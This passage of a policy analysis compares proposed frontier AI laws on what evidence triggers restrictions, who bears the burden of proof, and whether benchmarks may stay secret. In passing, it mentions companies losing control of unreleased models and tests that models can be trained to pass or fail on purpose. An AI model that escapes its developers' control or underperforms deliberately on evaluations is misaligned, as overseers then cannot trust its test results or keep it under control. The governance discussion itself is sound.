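| SB 53 and RAISE Act | A missed duty or a broken promise | The developer | The state must show a violation | No direct power over release |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Risk that the developer or the Commission finds unacceptable | The developer, often with outside evaluators, and the Commission | The developer must justify accepting the risk | Release and continued availability |
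| Executive Order 14409 | A classified cyber score | Government agencies | No public duty on either side | Timing of release, by agreement |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The developer, auditors and licensed verifiers | The Commerce Secretary must justify an order | Development, release and internal use |
| MONITOR Act | A planned release | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs approval | Release |
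| SAFE AI Act draft | A model that fails federal standards or seems unacceptably dangerous | Government evaluators | The developer must meet the standards | Release, internal use and the pace of development |

FRONTIER's July version describes in most detail how evidence would lead to a restriction. Any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the government. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

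Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to withdraw it once the developer met those conditions or the risk passed. This would improve on the June order against Anthropic, which had no announced end condition. But the time limits suit some kinds of evidence better than others. Testers can repeat a cyberattack on a simulated network within days. The Active Site trial ran for eight weeks, longer than a provisional order would last, and its results came about six months later. An official worried about biological risks would have to rely on tests that researchers had already finished.

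The word "imminent" also fits some dangers poorly. It plainly covers a bypass that criminals are using today, but it is harder to apply to a model that might help someone cause an epidemic within a few years, even if the model's expected harm is larger. With open weights, the best time to act is before publication, when no attacker has the model yet. FRONTIER's July version defines an imminent risk as "present or impending", which could cover this case, but a court might read it narrowly.

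The verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1% yearly chance of causing an accident with 10,000 deaths and brings $20 billion a year in benefits. Its expected toll is 100 deaths a year, or $0.8 billion at the earlier rate of $8 million each. This is far less than the benefits, so the model would pass, even though the risk is many times higher than nuclear regulators would accept. The July text would allow a substantial chance of disaster if a model's ordinary benefits were large enough, unless the regulator added a separate limit on catastrophic risk through its minimum requirements for company frameworks.

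Under MONITOR, a developer would have to obtain a licence first, so officials would not need proof of an emergency. The SAFE draft combines federal standards with a power to block. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but criticise its timing, because the Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once while most other measures would wait 18 months. If the standards are among the delayed measures, officials could stop a model long before any rule defined what was acceptable.

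The SAFE draft is also the only one of the three that would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It could require companies to set and keep to limits on that growth or on the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Because the expected harm from automated research is hard to estimate, supporters of such limits need another measure, such as the speed limit in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, and evidence that companies cannot easily game it. Microsoft's call in December 2026 for mandatory testing and an evidence-based debate about banning some capabilities raises a similar measurement problem, since banning a capability requires an agreed test of whether a model has it.

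### Who has to prove what

Lawyers distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade the decision-maker, and a law can assign each duty to a different party. The July version of FRONTIER would require the developer to write frameworks, admit auditors and report incidents, but the Secretary would have to justify an emergency order if the developer challenged it at a hearing.

Who bears the burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. Suppose 5% of advanced models are dangerous, and a test flags 80% of dangerous models but also 10% of safe ones. About 30% of flagged models are then dangerous, compared with 1.2% of models that pass. Suppose also that one country restricts a model only if the state shows that the chance of danger is above 20%, while another allows a model only if the developer shows that it is below 2%. Both countries would restrict a flagged model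 and allow one that passes, but the first would allow an untested model and the second would restrict it.

| Test result | Chance that the model is dangerous | State must show more than 20% | Developer must show less than 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30% | Restricted | Restricted |
| Passed | 1.2% | Allowed | Allowed |
| Not tested | 5% | Allowed | Restricted |

The two countries' rules differ only in how they treat untested models, though they sound like opposites. In the first country, a developer with doubts about its model does better by not testing it, while in the second it has to test to sell anything. The level of proof required can matter as much as who has to supply it. If the state had to show a chance above 50% that a model was dangerous, even flagged models would be left unrestricted, because most of them are safe.

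Developers control the model and its records, which is a reason to make them pay for good tests, whoever has to persuade the decision-maker afterwards. Outsiders cannot test a model they cannot access. In a letter to Senate leaders in September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They asked for government standards and mandatory independent audits, arguing that voluntary disclosure reveals only what companies choose to share. Their complaint is a stronger argument for compulsory testing than for presuming that every untested model is dangerous.

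A developer may be unable to meet a full duty to show safety because, as Krueger points out, tests can reveal danger but not prove safety. Any licence that demands proof has this problem. A licensing authority can avoid it by requiring a specific result, such as a pass on an agreed test with a known error rate, and accepting some remaining risk. Kapoor and Narayanan would still object that a government should have to justify limits on people who have harmed nobody. Their objection is strongest when officials want to switch off a service that hospitals or businesses already use.

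The effect of both systems depends on staffing. Suppose companies submit 30 models a year and an agency can review 20. Under licensing, the other ten wait, whether or not they are dangerous, but if the agency can only order a halt after finding danger, those ten are released unexamined. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that a proposed federal release gate would restrict developers only to the extent that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has the capacity to run it. It also suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government-run tests could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

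The workload looks manageable. If each of those 30 reviews occupied one team for 30 days, they would keep about two and a half teams busy for a year, although the agency would need more because companies often release models at the same time. Finding qualified people would be harder than paying them. Private verifiers could expand faster than the agency, but under the July version of FRONTIER, the developer would hire the firm that assesses it. The bill would license these firms and have Congress's audit office report each year on their independence from the AI industry. Verifiers may still hesitate to report bad news if doing so would lose them a client, so the regulator could instead assign verifiers and collect their fees from developers.

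Publishing weights can't be undone, which is a good reason to let the access level determine who must provide evidence. A developer could be required to show, before publishing weights, that the model passes tests run with its safeguards removed. For a hosted service already on sale, the state could be required to justify a shutdown, but not a temporary order to block one dangerous function. FRONTIER's July version would require less of developers. They would have to publish a risk report before or when they deploy a model, so the report and the weights could appear on the same day.

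A new law can also weaken existing powers. The July version would have made its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would have ruled out a repeat of the June export-control order on those grounds, which would please people who think officials acted without enough evidence. But it would also have made any gap in the new definition harder to fill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a leaked draft Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today.

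### Whether the evidence may stay secret

Security officials have good reasons to hide some evidence. A list of tasks that a model completed could show attackers which ones to try, and details of an unpatched software flaw would help them immediately. Publishing intelligence about a foreign government's use of a model could expose the source. Published test questions lose their value because developers can train a model to do well or badly on them. FRONTIER's July version would address several such concerns by letting developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive material from their public reports.

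These reasons do not justify withholding everything the White House has withheld. Test questions and detailed results need the most protection. Whether to withhold thresholds is harder to decide, because developers need to know them to prepare safeguards in time but could also aim to score just below them. The general procedure needs much less protection. According to Constantin, only the August framework's benchmarks and thresholds are classified, so the government could publish the steps of a review, the time limits and the right of reply without revealing any tests.

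The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. If the benchmark overstates what a model can do on a real network, outside experts have no way to notice. If instead a model narrowly misses a badly designed threshold, it gets no 30-day review, and secrecy keeps the public from learning that the test was poor.

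The same publication criticises the lack of public criteria for trusted partners. If the government rejects a power company, the company cannot tell whether it failed on security, on the importance of its work or on something irrelevant. Answering that question does not require a classified benchmark. The publication suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, consult the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

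### Letting cleared outsiders check

For the benchmark, the Federation of American Scientists proposes assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. The assessors would evaluate the evidence, and officials with security clearances would make the final decision, as happens when the government approves cloud services for its own use.

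The proposal would probably catch technical errors, and its extra time and expense seem small compared with the harm from wrongly closing a widely used model. It is less convincing as a check on the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres, and several of them depend on the department for funding. A centre might be more willing to correct a statistical mistake than to report that its sponsor had exaggerated a threat. Adding a reviewer paid by Congress or appointed by a court would reduce this problem.

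In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff wrote in September that placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies was among the most promising ideas for regulation. Such monitors could see evidence that a company wants to keep from its rivals. But if they report only to the government, the public still has to trust the monitors and the government. Under the July version of FRONTIER, companies would publish redacted audit reports, and Congress would receive every emergency order.

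A hearing is of little use to a developer challenging an order if the developer cannot see the evidence. In some national security cases, British courts use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who examine secret material on behalf of someone excluded from it. A cleared engineer could do the same for an AI company and check, for instance, whether weaker models can produce the same result. Special advocates can rarely discuss the secret material with the person they represent, and an engineer under the same rule could not ask the developer why its model behaved as it did. The government could reduce this problem by giving the company a summary that identifies the capability in question without explaining how to use it.

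Officials could also deposit a secret threshold with an independent body before they test a model, so that the body could later confirm that nobody had changed the threshold after seeing the score. Once a newer benchmark replaced the one used in the test, the government could publish the old questions and results, leaving out any details that were still dangerous. Researchers could then check whether the test had predicted real attacks, and Congress could judge whether to trust the next restriction as much.
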